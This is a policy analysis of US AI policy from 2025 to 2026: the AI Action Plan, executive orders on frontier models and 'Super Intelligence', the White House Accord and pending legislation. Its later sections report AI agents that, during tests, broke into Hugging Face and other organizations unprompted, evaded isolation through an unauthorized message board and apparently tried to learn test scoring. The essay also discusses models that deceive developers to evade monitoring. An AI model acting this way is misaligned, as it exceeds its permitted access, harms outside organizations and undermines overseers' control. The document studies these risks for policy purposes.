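In October 2025, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly went further than the other critics, arguing in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan itself makes a disaster more likely. They wrote that promoting a national race gives everyone a reason to hurry, and that removing rules makes it more likely that someone will develop AGI on systems connected to the internet. They exaggerated some details. The plan did not rescind Biden's order, which Trump had already rescinded six months earlier, and it did not require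 the repeal of every state law that hinders AI.

Martin and Kelly's main argument rests on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which governments should act against a possible enormous harm even when its probability is uncertain. The argument doesn't depend on those details or on a date. They accept that AGI may be unlikely in the next few decades, but argue that even a low probability justifies action if the harm is extreme. They cite a 2022 survey in which many AI researchers put the risk as high as 10 percent, though only about 17 percent of the researchers contacted replied.

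An official who believed in the race could use the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. A dictatorship that controlled the world's most powerful AI might also cause enormous harm, though the probability is uncertain. Vance reasoned this way in his answer to Douthat, fearing that a pause would leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI. The principle doesn't show which danger to guard against unless someone compares how likely they are and how much a given policy would change each one. The White House didn't make that comparison in the plan, and neither did Martin and Kelly.

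Their proposed treaty partly avoids the dilemma, because limits that bind both sides don't put either one behind. It would cover only the conditions under which companies develop frontier and AGI models, with duties to report and submit to verification. A few leading AI countries could begin, and a short framework agreement could come before detailed rules, as it did with climate change.

Martin and Kelly admit that checking compliance would be much harder than it is for nuclear weapons, and they point to the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that an imperfect treaty still helps. But the Soviet Union helped launch that convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons program in violation of it. A country that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have at least as strong a motive to cheat. A treaty might still be worth negotiating, but nobody could have promised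 one in July 2025, and the administration had only recently turned away from international rules at Paris.

### Whether near-term measures are enough

Most of this disagreement is about whether measures that officials can justify by near-term risks also protect against loss of control. If they do, the drafters lost almost nothing by leaving the subject out, and gained support from people who would have objected to including it. Otherwise, the omission hid a gap in the plan's protections.

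There is a serious argument that they do. A system that can't break into computers, deceive its testers or work for long without help is unlikely to escape anyone's control. Testing for hacking ability therefore helps detect the risk of both misuse and loss of control. Securing data centers against foreign spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Interpretability research that the Defense Department funds to improve reliability could also reveal a model's hidden plans.

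Misuse and loss of control require different responses once a warning arrives. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into most corporate networks. To prevent misuse, the developer offers the model to only 200 vetted customers, so the number of people who could use it to attack a hospital falls from millions to a few thousand. Inside the company, engineers still run thousands of copies to write code and help train the next model. The restriction doesn't affect what those copies might do without instructions. To guard against that, the company would need to monitor them, limit what they can reach, and give someone the authority to stop the work.

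Testing differs too, because a model that refused every malicious request would pass a test for misuse but could still act against its operators without being told to.

People who think the near-term measures are enough usually expect systems to slip out of control in small ways first, so that officials can study each incident and tighten the rules, as they would after a series of cyberattacks. People who disagree worry about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, which would leave no small incidents to learn from. Nobody in 2025 had the evidence to settle that question, so it was reasonable to prepare for both possibilities. Because the plan never named loss of control, it gave agencies little reason to prepare for the second. It was defensible to leave out a date for AGI, but leaving out the hazard was a mistake, though a limited one, because so much of the research the plan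 called for was useful anyway.

### What 2026 adds

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations during tests without anyone telling them to. These incidents strengthen the argument for naming loss of control in the plan, because loss of control became a practical problem for companies while experts still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Officials needed to address it before experts agreed on AGI.

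The incidents also support those who expected small warnings. The companies found out what had happened, the damage was limited, and by October federal agencies had expanded the plan's vague passage on incident response into guidance on such agents. That took them almost 15 months, even with real incidents to motivate them. The cases can't show that a system able to conceal its behavior completely is impossible, because such a system would not have appeared among them.

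The incidents don't prove that the White House should have published an early date for AGI, because officials could judge a forecast in July 2025 only by the evidence they had then. A 20 percent estimate may still have been right if the event happened, since one in five such events should happen. The incidents also weren't the arrival of AGI, so even a forecaster who expected AGI in 2026 can't claim them as a success.

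Officials lacked a prepared response in 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on his June interview, Ball complained that the administration had imposed global export controls on frontier models "with about 90 minutes' notice", contrary to the spirit of the plan. Ball was about to join a company that such controls could affect, so he was not a neutral judge. But even without a date for AGI, officials could have decided in 2025 which abilities would call for restrictions, who would impose them and how much warning allies would get.

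## How later presidential orders treated frontier risk and the term "Super Intelligence"

After the Action Plan came out, Trump signed four executive orders concerning the AI race, how fast AI will advance, or the dangers of the most capable models. None gives a date for AGI or mentions loss of control. Only the first two use the word "race". The last made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for every kind of AI.

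| Order | Race | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14363, on the Genesis Mission, 24 November 2025 | "race for global technology dominance" | Deadlines for a research platform, no forecast of AI's abilities | Theft of data and research |
| 14365, on state AI laws, 11 December 2025 | "race with adversaries for supremacy" | The "earliest days" of a revolution | State regulation |
| 14409, on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | No race, but "global AI dominance" | Deadlines of 30 and 60 days, no forecast | People who use AI to break into computers |
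| 14434, on "Super Intelligence", 29 September 2026 | No race; America is "at the forefront" | A "new era" that has already begun | None |

### Two more orders about a race

In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump wrote that America was in a "race for global technology dominance" in developing AI. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that AI agents could test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. A congressional commission had made the same comparison a year earlier when it recommended a program to reach AGI, but Trump's order aimed to speed up science in general and did not mention AGI.

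Automated research is central to the fear of a sudden takeoff, but the Genesis order treats security mainly as protecting the platform and its data from outsiders. It contains little on how scientists should supervise the agents.

Trump's order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came 17 days later. He wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". He described the race as one against "adversaries", whereas the plan's introduction had referred to "competitors". He argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

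The president's example of a harmful state law was a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination. California had recently passed a very different law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. At the end of 2025, California law therefore covered loss of control, which the White House had left out of its plan, while the president was looking for ways to overturn state AI laws.

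### The order on frontier models

Executive Order 14409 is the administration's most detailed policy on frontier models. The White House abandoned an earlier draft on 21 May 2026, twelve days before Trump signed the final version. The draft apparently gave the government more time with new models. Industry representatives had argued that "the longer timeline" would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a notice for people who run technology at universities. The final order has a shorter period, so the objection probably had some influence, but it is unclear whether it was the only reason for dropping the draft.

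The central part of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure in four steps:

1. Officials design a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do on those tests to count as a "covered frontier model".
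3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who then get the model before everyone else.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, though they are often described as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 April and to the public on 1 June, the government could have it from 2 March. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework.

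The arrangement makes sense as a way to give defenders a head start. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to both a hospital's security staff and a criminal. If the hospital gets it two months earlier, its staff can find and fix flaws before the criminal can look for them. The order also directs the Treasury to run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get the tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders still have to act quickly, since a small utility that takes a year to install a patch gains little from learning about the flaw two months earlier.

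This is the first capability threshold in the administration's AI policy. Biden's order set its reporting threshold by computing power, which would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking and catch a huge one that wasn't. The NSA's tests measure hacking ability directly. Because the tests are secret, attackers can't learn from them which skills matter, and developers will find it harder to train a model to pass. But outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set the threshold so high that it covers almost nothing. As of September, the White House had not published the resulting framework.

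Unlike the plan, the order sets deadlines. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, lists the tasks with their due dates, beginning with the protection of national security computer systems by 2 July 2026. The testing process and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. These dates apply to officials' tasks, and Trump wrote only "As these capabilities evolve" about how fast the technology would develop.

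### Hacking ability as the trigger

Only cyber capability can make a model "covered". The procedure does not include help with biological and chemical weapons, the other main frontier-model risk in the plan, or autonomy, meaning how long and how independently a system can act.

A model that is superb at hacking but acts only when told to would probably be a covered frontier model. A model that is mediocre at hacking but, in tests, keeps working after its operators tell it to stop and tries to hide this from them would not be covered, even though its operators can't reliably control it.

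A model able to escape its operators would probably also hack well, so NSA testers might notice some dangerous systems. But in a skill test, they tell the model to break into something and measure how well it does. To find out whether a model would break in without being asked, testers have to give it some other task, leave a way out, and watch what it does. The order doesn't call for such a test, although nothing prevents the NSA from adding one.

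The order mentions AI agents only once, in a section on crime. Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". The person prosecuted would be whoever sent the agent. The main federal hacking law generally applies to people who access a computer intentionally, so prosecutors would have a much harder case if an agent broke in during a test without anyone intending it.

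### No licensing

The order bars officials from treating its procedure for frontier models as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Developers can choose whether to take part with each model.

The limit applies only to one section of one order, so it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or affect powers that officials already have under other laws. Ball's complaint that same month about sudden export controls on frontier models shows that the administration was willing to use one of those powers.

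The White House could set up a voluntary system in two months without Congress, and companies share information more freely with officials who can't punish them for it. But the companies most likely to stay out are the ones for which the system matters most. A laboratory that is behind its rivals and short of money has the strongest reason to skip a month of government testing. If three companies take part and a fourth releases an equally capable model without warning, defenders lose their head start against all four models.

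The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a continuation of earlier policy that would ensure America "continues to dominate globally". It describes the Action Plan as having called for removing onerous regulations, rather than for testing frontier models for national security risks, the part of the plan that the order most resembles. However, the plan gave the testing to CAISI, while the order gives the decisive role to the NSA. The order doesn't name CAISI, only the head of its parent agency, NIST, as one of the officials to consult.

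### Agents that broke in without instructions

Weeks after Trump signed the order, AI companies began to disclose a kind of cyberattack that the order didn't cover. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers had probably been its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

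METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been involved in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

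On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that its staff or contractors had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest break-in was in April. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

These cases don't meet the strictest definition of loss of control, because the companies could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended. A system that is easy to switch off is still out of control while nobody notices what it is doing, and a faster or more careful group of agents could do much more in a week.

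The June procedure would not have helped much. Its main protection is early access shortly before a developer gives a model to partners, and these agents attacked while still in testing. Developers can ask the government about models under development, but only about how well the models hack. OpenAI was already testing for that, so the answer would have told it little new.

These disclosures can't have prompted the June order, which came first. Crowell & Moring's article on that autumn's policies, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the order as "seemingly" a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It also credits the recent breaches by agents with heightening concern about safety and helping to prompt new state laws on incident reporting and audits. The breaches probably also shaped the White House's actions in September, since the document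 it published then refers to models that get into systems in unintended ways.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page Accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

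The law firm Arnold & Porter lists its four layers of control in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026):

| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The developer | Monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways" |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
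| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

The clause on unintended access comes closer to describing loss of control than anything else Trump has signed. It covers actions a model takes without being told to, and it applies during training, which the June procedure barely addresses. Arnold & Porter's summary also lists the "alignment" of models among the things companies are to monitor. In the Action Plan, that word meant agreement with the Chinese Communist Party when it was applied to models.

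The four layers would apply to the Hugging Face attack roughly as follows. The first should have kept the agents off the internet and raised an alarm when they began posting to an unauthorized board. The second should have found the weak isolation beforehand. If both failed, an auditor might have caught the weakness in a yearly review, and the directors would have wanted to know why tracing the attack took a week. But the layers, as the two firms describe them, include no duty to tell the government or the victim.

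Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", and the text says only that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Arnold & Porter identifies some ways the Accord could still bind companies indirectly. If a publicly traded company tells investors that an independent auditor checks its models, and none does, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could treat that as a misleading statement. Government agencies and large customers could write the four layers into their contracts. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might compare its conduct with what the six companies promised, even if the developer never signed.

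The June order's framework and the Accord are both voluntary, so the Accord is a smaller shift toward a lighter approach than Crowell & Moring suggested. They differ in who examines the models and what the examiners look for. Under the June order, government testers use secret tests to look for one danger. Under the Accord, auditors chosen by the companies look for several, including models that act on their own, but these auditors are weaker examiners than the government testers. A company that took both seriously would be better protected than under either one alone.

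Biden had already obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, as Crowell & Moring notes.

At the White House that day, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In Paris he had warned that incumbents ask for safety rules because the rules help them against smaller rivals. Under the Accord, six of the largest companies will "meet regularly to establish standards" that they think every company training and deploying frontier models should follow. If the Accord became law, Vance's warning would apply to it.

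The meetings also carry a legal risk for the signatories. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A promise to share safety standards is easier to defend in court than a promise to slow down together, so fear of lawsuits could keep the companies from discussing a joint slowdown.

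### How "Super Intelligence" became the name for AI

Trump began renaming AI "Super Intelligence" a week before the Accord. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and Kratsios used the new term at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. In *'Super Intelligence'*, an article explaining the term to defense readers, Croxton (2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art".

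Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), made the name official a few hours after the Accord's signatories met. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The old term remains in laws because a president can't rewrite them.

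The order defines "Super Intelligence" much more broadly than its reasoning supports. Trump justified the new name by pointing to "today's frontier systems", which he said do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence and increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". That reasoning applies to a few dozen models at most. But the order gives the term the same broad definition that an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), gives artificial intelligence, so it also covers a bank's program for flagging suspicious card payments, even one from twenty years ago.

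According to Hindustan Times, the White House wanted a better name for AI, which was unpopular. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI. If so, "Super Intelligence" was a strange choice, because people worried about human extinction were already using that term for what they feared. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred the new name.

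In the same week as Trump's speech to the United Nations, members of Congress proposed to ban superintelligence in the older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines the term as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying humanity or taking power away from it. The second part of that definition describes what researchers fear from loss of control. The executive branch, by contrast, now uses the term broadly enough to cover spam filters. A developer who broke the bill's ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

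### What the new name does to forecasts

A date for superintelligence used to be a prediction about a capability, but since the order, the term "Super Intelligence" in an official document implies no particular level of capability. If the Energy Department wrote in 2027 that "SI will transform drug discovery within five years", this would mean under the order that AI will do so, which many cautious people would accept. A reader who knows the term from Bostrom would take it to mean that machines will surpass the best scientists by 2032. The two terms differ only in their capital letters and a space, so they sound the same in a speech.

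The reverse mistake could do more harm. In 2028, an official who wanted to dismiss the danger could say that the country had lived with Super Intelligence for two years and nothing terrible had happened. That would be true in the government's sense of the term, and it would seem to refute warnings about something else. Opponents of AI can also use the ambiguity, by arguing that the government admits the technology is already superintelligent yet refuses to regulate it.

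Government scientists who expect real superintelligence soon also need a word for it. The order doesn't mention "artificial general intelligence", and it is unclear whether agencies may still use that term, must avoid it because it contains the forbidden words, or should translate it. Scientists could instead describe the capability, for example as "systems that outperform the leading experts in nearly every field". That would probably be clearer than either term, though too long for a headline.

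The new term also changes how to search for timeline claims. A search for "superintelligence" in the Action Plan finds nothing, which is informative. In a federal document from late 2026, a search that also matches "super intelligence" may find the term on every page even if the document makes no predictions. A search for "artificial intelligence" may miss relevant documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warned companies that a document without the old term may simply be using the new one.

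The meaning of "artificial intelligence" changed in a similar way. The scientists who adopted the name in the 1950s hoped to make machines that could do anything a mind can do. Over the following decades people applied it to chess programs, speech recognition and advertising software, and in the early 2000s some researchers began using "artificial general intelligence" for the original ambition. They didn't need a government's permission, and researchers can invent another word now. But that change took half a century, during which specialists learned to say which kind of AI they meant. Trump changed the meaning of "Super Intelligence" overnight, while Congress was debating a bill that depended on the old one.

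### The definition that officials still owe

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a better federal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", the passage about frontier systems. He must say whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the one in the statute, and what other laws would need changing. No proposal appears to have been published by early December. The order doesn't require the White House to publish one, as Arnold & Porter pointed out.

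A definition based on section 1 would be much narrower than the current one. It would also need some measure of ability, because what counts as "frontier" changes every few months. The White House wants the definition to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, which would be hard to write into law. If the definition covered whatever is most capable at a given time, a model could qualify as Super Intelligence in March but not in December without having changed. If it named a fixed ability, officials would have to decide how capable a system must be, a question the plan's drafters avoided.

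Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal commentary, predicts that the proposal would affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws governing federal AI research and standards. If Congress replaced the old definition with one for frontier systems, a grant program for "artificial intelligence" might no longer pay for a study of software used to decide who gets a loan.

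Mondaq also expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, in which he promoted American technology and opposed new international bodies to govern it. The proposal may follow the speech's politics, but the speech was about who should govern AI and gives little guidance on which systems the definition should cover.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump said its job is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*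 (Carter, 2026). The reported charter lists Sacks as an outside participant, so one of the plan's signatories has a part in its successor policy.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, it will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The newspaper relied on media reports because the White House had released few details.

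The most important item in the reported charter is whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass the safeguards in their systems, which the Force is to consider. The plan included no reporting duties for developers, and the guidance that federal agencies published in October only asks companies to share information. A legal duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack as a hacking incident. Whether it would cover an agent that got around its limits but did no harm outside the company depends on whether "attempts to bypass safeguards" refers to users who trick a model into answering forbidden questions, to the model's own behavior, or to both.

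Clayton, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, has said he expects the government's approach to develop through dialogue, and he pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both systems are mandatory. The Federal Reserve sends examiners into large banks, tests whether they could survive a crisis, and can restrict them if they could not. Similar oversight of AI developers would go well beyond the Accord, but Clayton has not said that he wants it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

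### The claim about the SEC

On 28 November, the day the proposed definition was due, Trump posted a complaint about a Fox News host who kept saying "artificial". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes him as adding that Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman, "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". In October, Trump had written that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY".

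The September order applies only to the executive branch, so an SEC requirement would extend the new name to private companies. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes how the SEC might impose it. Its staff could issue guidance and then question companies whose filings used the old name. A binding rule would probably have to go through formal rulemaking, including an estimate of its compliance costs. Companies could also challenge it in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave any details, so far leaving Trump's claim as the only basis for the requirement.

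Such a rule would also work against the SEC's main purpose of making sure investors get accurate information. A company that uses software to sort invoices and a company trying to build a system smarter than any person would both have to tell investors that they were developing Super Intelligence, although the second is taking a far larger risk.

### The new Congress

Only Congress can change the legal definition, and Republicans will lose control of both chambers in January 2027, so Kratsios's definition will then need Democratic votes. Democrats won the November midterms by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some Democrats want to go much further than any of Trump's orders. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence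 as the first item on the party's agenda.

The FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, is a more likely starting point. Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, but she has been reworking it and may go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require developers to report more kinds of safety incidents. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more AI with few people involved, and to submit to audits of it.

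That last provision concerns the process Sacks was arguing about when he dismissed a rapid takeoff in August 2025. Auditors could check how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing, even if people disagreed about when AGI would arrive or what "Super Intelligence" meant. Obernolte had not yet accepted the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. Democrats alone would be 31 votes short of overriding him in the House and 11 short in the Senate.
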